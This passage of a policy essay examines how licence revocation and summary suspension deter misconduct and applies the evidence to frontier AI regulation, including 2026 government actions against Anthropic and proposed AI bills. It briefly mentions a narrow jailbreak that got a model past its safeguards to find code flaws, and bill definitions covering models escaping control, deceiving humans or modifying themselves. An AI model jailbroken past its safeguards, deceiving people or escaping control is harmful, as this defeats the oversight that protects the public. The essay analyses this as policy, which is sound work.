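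Braithwaite acknowledges that the data cannot show how effective the 96 agencies were. The Tribunal may have got what it wanted by expressing mild disapproval, or it may have wanted very little. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the "big gun" idea as a general theory of regulation. Its evidence is that nonviolent resistance movements succeed more often than armed ones, which has little bearing on licences.

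Moving up the pyramid also takes time. A regulator that needs a year for each step could still be issuing fines when a developer finishes its second or third model. Braithwaite's theory was partly a response to work on repeated dealings, in which each side can respond to the other's last move. The theory suits a factory with small monthly leaks much better than a laboratory whose first serious mistake might be irreversible. To address that danger, the regulator would need to be able to start near the top, with a summary suspension.

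Some of Braithwaite's other assumptions favour a gentle approach to AI. He argues that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules. He also thinks that frequently punishing an industry leads it to resist and look for loopholes. There is a similar worry that ATF's crackdown made gun dealers less willing to report trafficking. The regulator still needs a credible penalty in reserve for companies that exploit its patience.

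### Whether revocation is rare because it works

A regulator rarely has to carry out a threat that works. If every licensee were sure that a serious violation would cost it its licence, none would commit one, and the regulator would have nothing to revoke. A low revocation rate could therefore be a sign of success. The number of revocations in a year is

licensees × share in serious violation × d × r,

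where r is again the chance of revocation once the regulator has found the violation. The result is zero if r is zero, but it is also zero if no licensee is in serious violation. A count of revocations can't distinguish the two.

The best way to tell whether the threat of revocation works is to look at the serious violations the regulator knew about. A strict regulator whose threat works will find few of them and revoke the licence in most of those cases. If a regulator finds many and revokes hardly any licences, the threat is weak.

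The threat of revocation was clearly not credible for gun dealers before 2021, because ATF rarely sought revocation even against dealers it had cited more than once for supplying guns to people barred from buying them. The threat from state medical boards is somewhat more credible, but the boards took no action against almost half of the doctors whom hospitals had sanctioned.

Reactors are harder to judge because so few now have known serious problems. Their owners may be careful partly because they fear the NRC, but they could be afraid of a long and costly shutdown rather than revocation.

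ATF's inspection results barely changed when gun dealers became about four times as likely to lose their licences, which suggests that fear of revocation was not the main reason dealers obeyed the rules. This is weaker evidence than the record of known violations, because the inspection results mostly concern paperwork.

*Bank supervision Russian style* studied the Russian central bank's decisions from 1999 to 2002 and found that banks were protected from losing their licences if they were in regions with few banks, were too big to discipline adequately, or lent to and borrowed from other banks. The central bank was also reluctant to act against banks that broke its limit on household deposits relative to capital, apparently because it feared alarming depositors. These findings, which cover a whole industry rather than a few famous cases, fit the hypothesis that regulators are lenient with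 licensees that are hard to replace.

The central bank changed course in 2013. *Quo Vadis?* (Goncharenko, Mamonov and colleagues, 2021) describes a long period in which it tolerated banks' false reports, followed by tight supervision and mass revocations. The change was not at first visible in the annual count, since the central bank had revoked twice as many licences in 2006, according to The Moscow Times' *State Boosts Grip on Economy With Bank Crackdown* (2013). In November 2013 it closed Master Bank, the country's 72nd largest, which had a cousin of President Putin on its board. Many had thought the bank too large and well connected to fall, although its dubious business was an open secret. Other well-connected banks could learn more from that closure than from dozens of closures of obscure banks.

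### Whether likelihood matters more than severity

Most research on deterrence concerns crimes by individuals. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Justice Department summary of work by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". *Deterrence*, a later chapter by Nagin, also finds much more evidence that certainty deters than that severity does. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

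*Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, notes, however, that severity mattered more than certainty in laboratory experiments, and that no earlier study of regulatory compliance had formally compared the two. Field studies probably deserve more weight because they involve real penalties, but the question is less settled for companies than for crimes such as burglary.

The simple formula gives no reason for certainty to matter more, because doubling d has exactly the same effect as doubling L. Nagin's chapter offers one explanation, which is that getting caught brings censure from other people as well as the official punishment. If exposure itself costs a developer E, the condition for deterrence becomes

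d × (q × L + E) > G.

Suppose exposure would cost the developer from the earlier example $2 billion in lost customers and staff. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, that adds $0.6 billion to the expected cost of a violation, twice as much as the threat of revocation does. Better detection would raise this expected cost even if the regulator never revoked a licence, as long as it published its findings.

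### Evidence from fines and escalating penalties

The closest evidence on how companies respond to one another's penalties comes from paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills overseen by 23 state and federal authorities. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month. Shimshack and Ward estimated how a fine changed the chance of a violation over the next two years, both at the fined mill and at others under the same authority. Their controls included inspections, mill size and lasting differences between states.

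Fining one mill reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64 per cent in the following year and 27 per cent in the year after that. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. Only about 2 per cent of mills were in violation in an average month to begin with, but the reduction is still large for one fine.

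Few violations in the sample led to any penalty, and only eight of the 23 authorities imposed fines for these pollutants. Mills could therefore learn a lot from a single fine, which showed that their regulator was willing to impose one. This supports the argument that one well-chosen penalty can greatly improve a regulator's reputation. But some of the improvement may have had other causes if authorities tended to start fining mills when they also became stricter in other ways.

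The finding should partly carry over to frontier AI, because a handful of rival developers would surely notice a penalty against one of them. The mills were otherwise very different. They reported their own violations every month, so d was high. The effect of a fine more than halved in its second year, but a regulator could fine one mill this year and another the next. A regulator with ten licensees can't maintain its reputation by revoking a licence every other year, because it would eventually run out of licensees. It would have to build most of its reputation with fines and suspensions, which might not convince developers that it would ever revoke a licence.

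*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) is the best test of whether penalties work better when they increase for repeat offenders. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts factories that seriously break air pollution rules on a list of high-priority violators, which brings more inspections and higher fines. For example, a Texas oil refinery went on the list after a benzene leak in 2011. When it had a smaller release the next year, its fine was double the usual amount. It left the list in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

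The paper uses data on American factories from 2007 to 2013 to estimate what fines, inspections, a place on the list and new equipment cost each plant, and then models how plants would behave under other rules. In the model, if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines, the damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent. If it instead kept the damage constant, fines would have to rise by 519 per cent.

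This evidence strongly supports the lower and middle parts of Braithwaite's pyramid. It gives less support to the idea that a more severe final penalty makes the milder ones work better. In the 2018 working paper version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, making fines rise more steeply for plants already on the list had only a small effect on pollution. But the study is about fines rather than the loss of a licence, and its results are predictions from a model, since the EPA never abolished escalation. Escalation also relies on first offences being tolerable, which is reasonable for a small leak but less so for the theft of a dangerous model.

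### Evidence from the loss of licences

Drivers provide the best evidence on licence loss itself. Some American state laws let officials suspend a licence soon after a driver fails or refuses a breath test, while others require a drunk-driving conviction first. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina (2007), in *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement*, compared the two kinds of law in 46 states, using monthly figures on fatal crashes from 1976 to 2002. They analysed each state separately, allowing for other trends and other measures against drunk driving, then combined the results.

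Suspending licences after a failed alcohol test, before any conviction, reduced drivers' involvement in fatal alcohol-related crashes by 5 per cent, saving at least 800 lives a year. Suspension after conviction had no discernible effect. The researchers conclude that the speed of a penalty matters more than its severity. Some of the difference may also be because suspension after a failed test is more certain than suspension that depends on a prosecution.

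The effect was similar for drivers who had drunk heavily and for those under the legal limit. This suggests that the laws made people in general more careful, rather than only taking drunk drivers off the road. The size of the effect is less certain. In a review, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, cites 12 older evaluations which found that various kinds of crash fell by an average of 13 per cent, but it warns that much of the research is dated.

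These results are encouraging for summary suspension, but an AI regulator could match the conditions of roadside suspension only for some violations. A breath test gives an objective result on the spot, and suspending one driver inconveniences few other people. A regulator might be able to check just as quickly whether a developer had exceeded a limit on computing power or left its model weights unencrypted, but establishing that a developer had been careless in judging a model's safety would take much longer.

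Removing dangerous operators from an industry can also protect the public without deterring anyone else. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, the economist Adam Soliman discussed crackdowns on American doctors who supplied opioids improperly. Acting against a single doctor reduced the supply of prescription opioids in the county by about 10 per cent, and the reduction grew over time. Part of that fall was the loss of the doctor's own prescriptions. Soliman thinks the crackdowns may also have disrupted supply networks, which is a separate effect from deterring other doctors.

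Closing one supplier can push its customers towards something worse. *Disrupting Drug Markets* (Soliman, 2025), using data from 2006 to 2014, found that many users switched to heroin after suppliers were closed, though total overdose deaths still fell. The benefit of closing a frontier developer would similarly depend on whether its customers and staff moved to a safer company or a more reckless one.

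## Cases in which governments have already halted AI systems

American governments have halted AI products within hours, and the fastest federal cases did not involve a licence. In June 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer, withdrew its two newest models from all customers after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. California has used licences against two car companies, Cruise and Tesla. The same state agency brought both cases, but the Cruise case took three weeks and the Tesla case took years.

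### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car also hit the pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

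On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the DMV suspended, with immediate effect, Cruise's permits to test cars without a driver and to offer them to the public. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives three main grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk. State rules oblige the DMV to suspend or revoke a testing permit at once if road safety requires it, so once the agency had concluded that it did, it could not have imposed only a fine.

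The DMV's second ground for the suspension was that Cruise had not disclosed full details of the collision, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. Cruise replied that it had shared its video promptly. The DMV depended on the company's own recordings to learn what the car had done, and suspending a company for an incomplete account gives others a reason to be candid.

The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to get its permits back. Cruise could keep testing cars with a human safety driver and had five days to appeal. It stopped its driverless service nationwide.

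The California Public Utilities Commission shared authority over driverless cars with the DMV. San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting the companies expand in the city, and was still asking it to reverse that expansion when the DMV suspended Cruise, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). With two regulators, either can stop a company that the other has approved, which makes a halt more likely but also makes the rules harder for the company to predict.

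General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed, since a service that cannot carry passengers earns nothing while its rivals improve. If so, a reversible penalty helped end the business even though the DMV never revoked a permit. Cruise was also easy to replace, because its passengers could take ordinary taxis.

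### Tesla's marketing

Tesla makes and sells cars in California under a manufacturer's licence and a dealer licence. From May 2021 it advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although the cars needed human supervision. The DMV filed formal charges against both licences in November 2023, a month after it suspended Cruise.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. In November the judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer's suspension would begin.

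Tesla complied, and in February 2026 the agency announced that the company had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would keep both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The announcement says California has "zero tolerance" for misleading advertising that endangers people. That overstates how strict the state was in this case, which lasted 25 months from charges to decision and ended without a penalty.

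Still, the threat seems to have worked. Tesla started adding the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" after the DMV filed charges, but kept using "Autopilot" until it faced a suspension with a set date. By then d, the chance of detection, was 1, and Tesla had good reason to think the DMV would carry out a penalty it had already ordered. Changing a word would also surely have cost Tesla less than losing a month of sales in a large market. The same threat might not persuade an AI developer to abandon a training run.

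Tesla nevertheless sued the DMV. Its complaint, dated 13 February, accuses the agency of having "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Tesla had already avoided the suspension, so the suit was mainly about its reputation. This suggests that bad publicity can matter to a company even when it no longer faces an official penalty.

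The DMV could act quickly against Cruise because it had found an urgent physical danger, whereas Tesla's case went through the ordinary steps. An AI developer that misdescribed its safety tests might, like Tesla, keep operating for years before a final decision.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch. Export controls normally limit which foreign countries and people may receive sensitive goods or technology. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required Anthropic to block every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and its own employees.

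The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It evidently could not check every user's nationality that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

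Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. It said the letter gave no details and officials had provided only verbal evidence, but it had seen a report it believed was the basis for the order. By Anthropic's account, someone had got Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

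If that account is complete, closing Fable 5 took little away from attackers, who could have used another model. But there are reasons to take the government's concern more seriously than Anthropic did. A responsible tester may demonstrate a technique on harmless flaws even if it would also uncover dangerous ones. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much of the same skill as finding one to exploit. And Anthropic could not know whether officials had evidence they had not shared.

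Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked a little information in particular circumstances, whereas a universal jailbreak would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. Before launch, testers from the American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak, so it relied on making them narrow or resource-intensive, and on monitoring use so that it could shut down attacks.

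Much of the dispute therefore depends on which standard the government applies. The known evidence against Fable 5 looks weak if the standard is whether a model adds to the danger from models already on sale. If the standard is whether anyone can get past the safeguards at all, Fable 5 failed, but so would every other frontier model. The government had published no criteria telling developers which standard it was using. Anthropic warned that the stricter one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

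Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made a safety fix and the government tested it. This suggests officials were worried about a real fault, but it does not show how serious the fault was, because a company with two of its main products switched off would fix even a trivial fault.

Export controls were also a poor match for this danger, because the order applied only to foreigners and an American criminal can misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign criminal can. Anthropic closed that gap by disabling the models for everyone. With better nationality checks, it could have complied with the order and left the jailbreak available to every American customer.

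The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American statute in this area, exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on notice to licensees and ordinary court review. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but 18 days is very little time to win one. The order was therefore fast partly because the safeguards that normally protect a licensee did not apply. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

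### The Pentagon's supply-chain labels

The American military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either use.

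According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

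Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off Claude that day. The following day, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it.

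The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. The only analysis was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. He relied on a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington where challenges under the 2018 law must be filed.

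**The California case.** On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the label under the 2010 law, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the label. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stood. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers lawfully.

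Her final ruling, on 27 August, confirmed the finding of retaliation. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a high security clearance. According to the memorandum, the risk had grown partly because the company was becoming hostile in the press. A day after Hegseth signed the determination, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

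Judge Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic had no licence, and she did not decide whether it had a property right. She found it sufficient that the government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. A company can therefore have a right to a fair procedure without holding a licence, although a licensee's claim would be simpler.

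The Pentagon's main stated fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. An early hearing would have greatly reduced the chance of this mistake, and waiting for one would probably have done little harm, because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

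The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the 2018 law. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reported that on 8 April the court refused to stay the label, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to decide the case quickly.

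At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the label two to one. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had broken neither the statute nor the Constitution.

The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed the law at hostile states and saboteurs. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something for any reason, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She objected that under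 the majority's reading a supplier becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling gave him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

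The government's best argument is that an army needs to know a tool will work when it is needed, and a supplier that forbids certain lawful uses creates some doubt about that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave this doubt too little weight. The Pentagon also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to phone for permission if they needed an exception during an operation.

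These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and nobody disputed that it could. They do not explain why a company that sells to the military should have to stop buying Claude for its own unrelated business, and the government conceded that no statute authorised that ban. The ban, at least, looks much more like punishment than protection.

The case is also some evidence against the idea that a government will be lenient with a supplier it depends on, since the Pentagon was a major customer of Anthropic and acted against it anyway. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the six-month transition gave the Pentagon time to replace Claude. He may have thought Anthropic was easier to replace than critics of the decision did.

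### How the cases compare

| Case | Legal power | Trigger | Time to take effect | Review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | State driverless-car permits | Collision and disputed disclosure | Immediately, 22 days after the collision | Appeal available afterwards | Service stopped, and General Motors later closed it |
| Tesla, charged November 2023 | State dealer and manufacturer licences | Misleading marketing | Never took effect; decision after 25 months | Hearing first, lawsuit afterwards | Tesla changed its marketing and kept both licences |
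| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Federal export controls | Reported jailbreak | Same day | No hearing beforehand | Controls lifted after 18 days |
| Pentagon label under the 2010 law, and the wider bans, February–March 2026 | Military purchasing law for the label; no statute for the ban on contractors | Contract dispute and public criticism | Agencies began to comply the same day | Blocked after 27 days | Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 |
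| Pentagon label under the 2018 law, March 2026 | Federal purchasing law | The same dispute | Immediately | Stay refused in April | Upheld in September 2026; rehearing request pending |

The quick cases show that a government can act before a training run or product launch is over without a licensing law. Commerce stopped two models faster than the DMV acted against Cruise. A licensing law for AI would be more useful for providing what the federal cases lacked: published grounds, a prompt hearing and a clear way to get permission back.

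How quickly a halt takes effect also depends on who controls the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because customers reached them through its own service, but Judge Lin found that the company could not have switched off the copies of Claude already installed on the Pentagon's systems.

The companies also had different ways to get the restrictions lifted. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps and told Tesla which word to drop. Commerce restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a fix and a test. The Pentagon made its label permanent, though Anthropic had 30 days to ask for reconsideration. The government said in court that it would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms. A safety regulator wants a company to fix a problem,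 so a penalty that no fix can end is a warning sign of reprisal.

Reprisals can weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. The earlier formula assumed that a developer that behaves well keeps its permission. Suppose instead that a careless developer has a chance v of being halted and a careful one has a chance s. With L and G as before, the threat deters only if

(v − s) × L > G.

A halt might cost a developer $5 billion, and a shortcut might be worth $0.5 billion. If careless developers face a 20 per cent chance of a halt and careful ones 2 per cent, the shortcut adds $0.9 billion to the expected cost, so the developer should avoid it. If the government also halts companies for political reasons, and careful developers face a 15 per cent chance while careless ones still face 20 per cent, the shortcut adds only $0.25 billion and becomes worth taking.

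The Pentagon case may be worse than that, because Anthropic described its two restrictions as safety limits. If developers conclude that keeping such limits makes a penalty more likely, s is higher than v for that choice, and the government's power gives them a reason to be less careful.

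## What current AI proposals say about taking permission away

Most of the AI bills introduced in Congress since 2025 would let the federal government stop a dangerous model without requiring its developer to hold a licence. The main exception is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would require companies to get permission before doing any work on advanced AI. Congress had passed none of these bills by mid-November 2026. Any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

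### Licences for the assessors

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It sorts them by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, while a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

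Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives no safety grounds for refusing or cancelling one. A company that works without a statement would pay $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. That is roughly 1 per cent of what even the smallest developer that counts as large spends on AI.

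Fines for breaking safety duties are higher, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. These duties include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that broke one duty for two months would owe at most about $60 million, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to order it to comply.

The bill's revocable licences go to private assessors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Every very large developer would have to hire one to report at least every six months on whether its precautions were good enough. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license the assessors, and would have to revoke an assessor's licence on finding any of the following:

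1. The plan it submitted for doing its work is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. It has departed from that plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models it verified do not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The assessor can escape this by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not applying it.
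5. Advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed to meet its other duties under the section of the bill on assessments.

An assessor could lose its licence on the fifth ground without doing anything wrong, so anyone counting revocations in future would have to separate these cases from misconduct. The fourth ground gives assessors a strong reason to put every weakness in writing, and they may be tempted to include trivial ones, which would make the serious warnings easier to miss.

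The fourth ground would also be hard to prove. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could carry more risk than a less useful one and still be acceptable. The law on bank charters similarly requires the OCC to consider whether a community could do without the bank.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after making one of these findings, but decides whether to make the finding and may have good reasons to hesitate. A developer whose assessor lost its licence would need a new assessor, and the bill sets no grace period for finding one. If there were only three or four assessors, the others might be fully booked or have a conflict of interest. Perhaps for this reason, the bill has the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many assessors there are and how much work they can take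 on.

An assessor could not shut down a developer. After receiving a report, the developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill would fine a developer for not replying, but it does not itself set a fine for rejecting the advice. The Under Secretary would write the rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

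The definitions leave two gaps. Because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending test, a developer that used its models only internally and sold nothing could spend $20 billion without needing the assessments or even a disclosure statement. The other gap is that the Under Secretary can raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better training methods let companies build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

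### Emergency orders against a model

Another part of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk is a present or impending one that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. An assessor that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

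Suppose an assessor reports that Northmoor, the invented laboratory, has a model that is getting out of its control. The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. Northmoor normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.
2. Northmoor has ten days to request a hearing.
3. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
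4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for up to 90 days. Without one, the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, or 45 days after it was served if that is sooner.
5. Northmoor can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the judge stays it.

The Secretary could renew a final order for 90 days at a time but would have to make a new finding each time. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years. The order would also cover models that the developer made by modifying the suspended one or by training largely on its outputs. Northmoor therefore could not get round the order by releasing a copy under a new name, as some gun dealers did by reopening their shops under new names.

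This amounts to a summary suspension, except that the developer has no licence to suspend. It includes some safeguards that were missing when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The order would have to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity", name any fix that would remove it, and state the criteria for lifting the restrictions. If the developer met those criteria, the Secretary would have to lift the restrictions.

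Under this bill, courts could not review a provisional order before a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional, so a developer could wait up to 45 days to challenge the evidence before a judge. The June restrictions, which lasted 18 days, could have ended before Anthropic got a decision from its hearing, let alone from a court. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would also conduct the hearing, whereas a pilot appeals to a board independent of the FAA.

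The bill would settle part of the dispute over what makes a model too dangerous. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore could not defend its model by pointing out that a rival's model would give the same answer. It could still argue that the likely harm fell short of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which would be a good argument in the case of a few minor software flaws.

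The President and other agencies could halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. Officials could avoid this limit by giving another reason. The Pentagon justified its labels mainly by the fear that Anthropic might interfere with military operations, so this clause would probably not have prevented the labels.

The emergency power deters only a narrow range of misconduct. It depends on what a model might do, so it doesn't cover a developer that behaves badly with a model that is not about to hurt anyone. If Northmoor falsified a safety report about a fairly harmless model, it would face fines but no suspension, and it would have no general permission to lose.

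### A charter to build advanced AI

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the act would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

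The company would need further permission for each system. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) reports that the company would also have to give the head of the department complete access to its data centres and computer systems. These hold points, backed by inspections, would make it much harder to skip a test unnoticed than under a system of written reports.

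*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar released early that month, proposes the "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate or evade the pause and prohibitions. This usually means forcibly dissolving a company, which goes well beyond revocation, since a company that has lost a licence can still do anything that does not require one. If the department applied this penalty to Google, the public would lose a search engine and an email service as well as an AI developer. People could also go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

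The sponsors' summary mentions no fine or suspension short of dissolution, and gives no separate grounds for withdrawing a charter. Braithwaite's theory predicts that a regulator with so few penalties would have trouble, because a company that filed its plans a month late could be confident that nobody would dissolve it. The penalties for individuals are more credible, because the government can punish an executive without closing the company. Wilkins reports that the bill would also let the government bar employees from the industry for ten years, which is much like revoking a pilot's certificate.

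The bill would also require the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from the models of a developer that has lost its permission, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

It is less clear when a company would be breaking the law. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons or modify their own functions. Stan, drawing on the bill's section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. This difference matters because today's leading models can already deceive people in tests. If the bill bans such systems outright, it might cover every frontier model now on sale. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge could end up deciding whether it does, although Wilkins reports that the bill lets the department define "advanced"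 AI and adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

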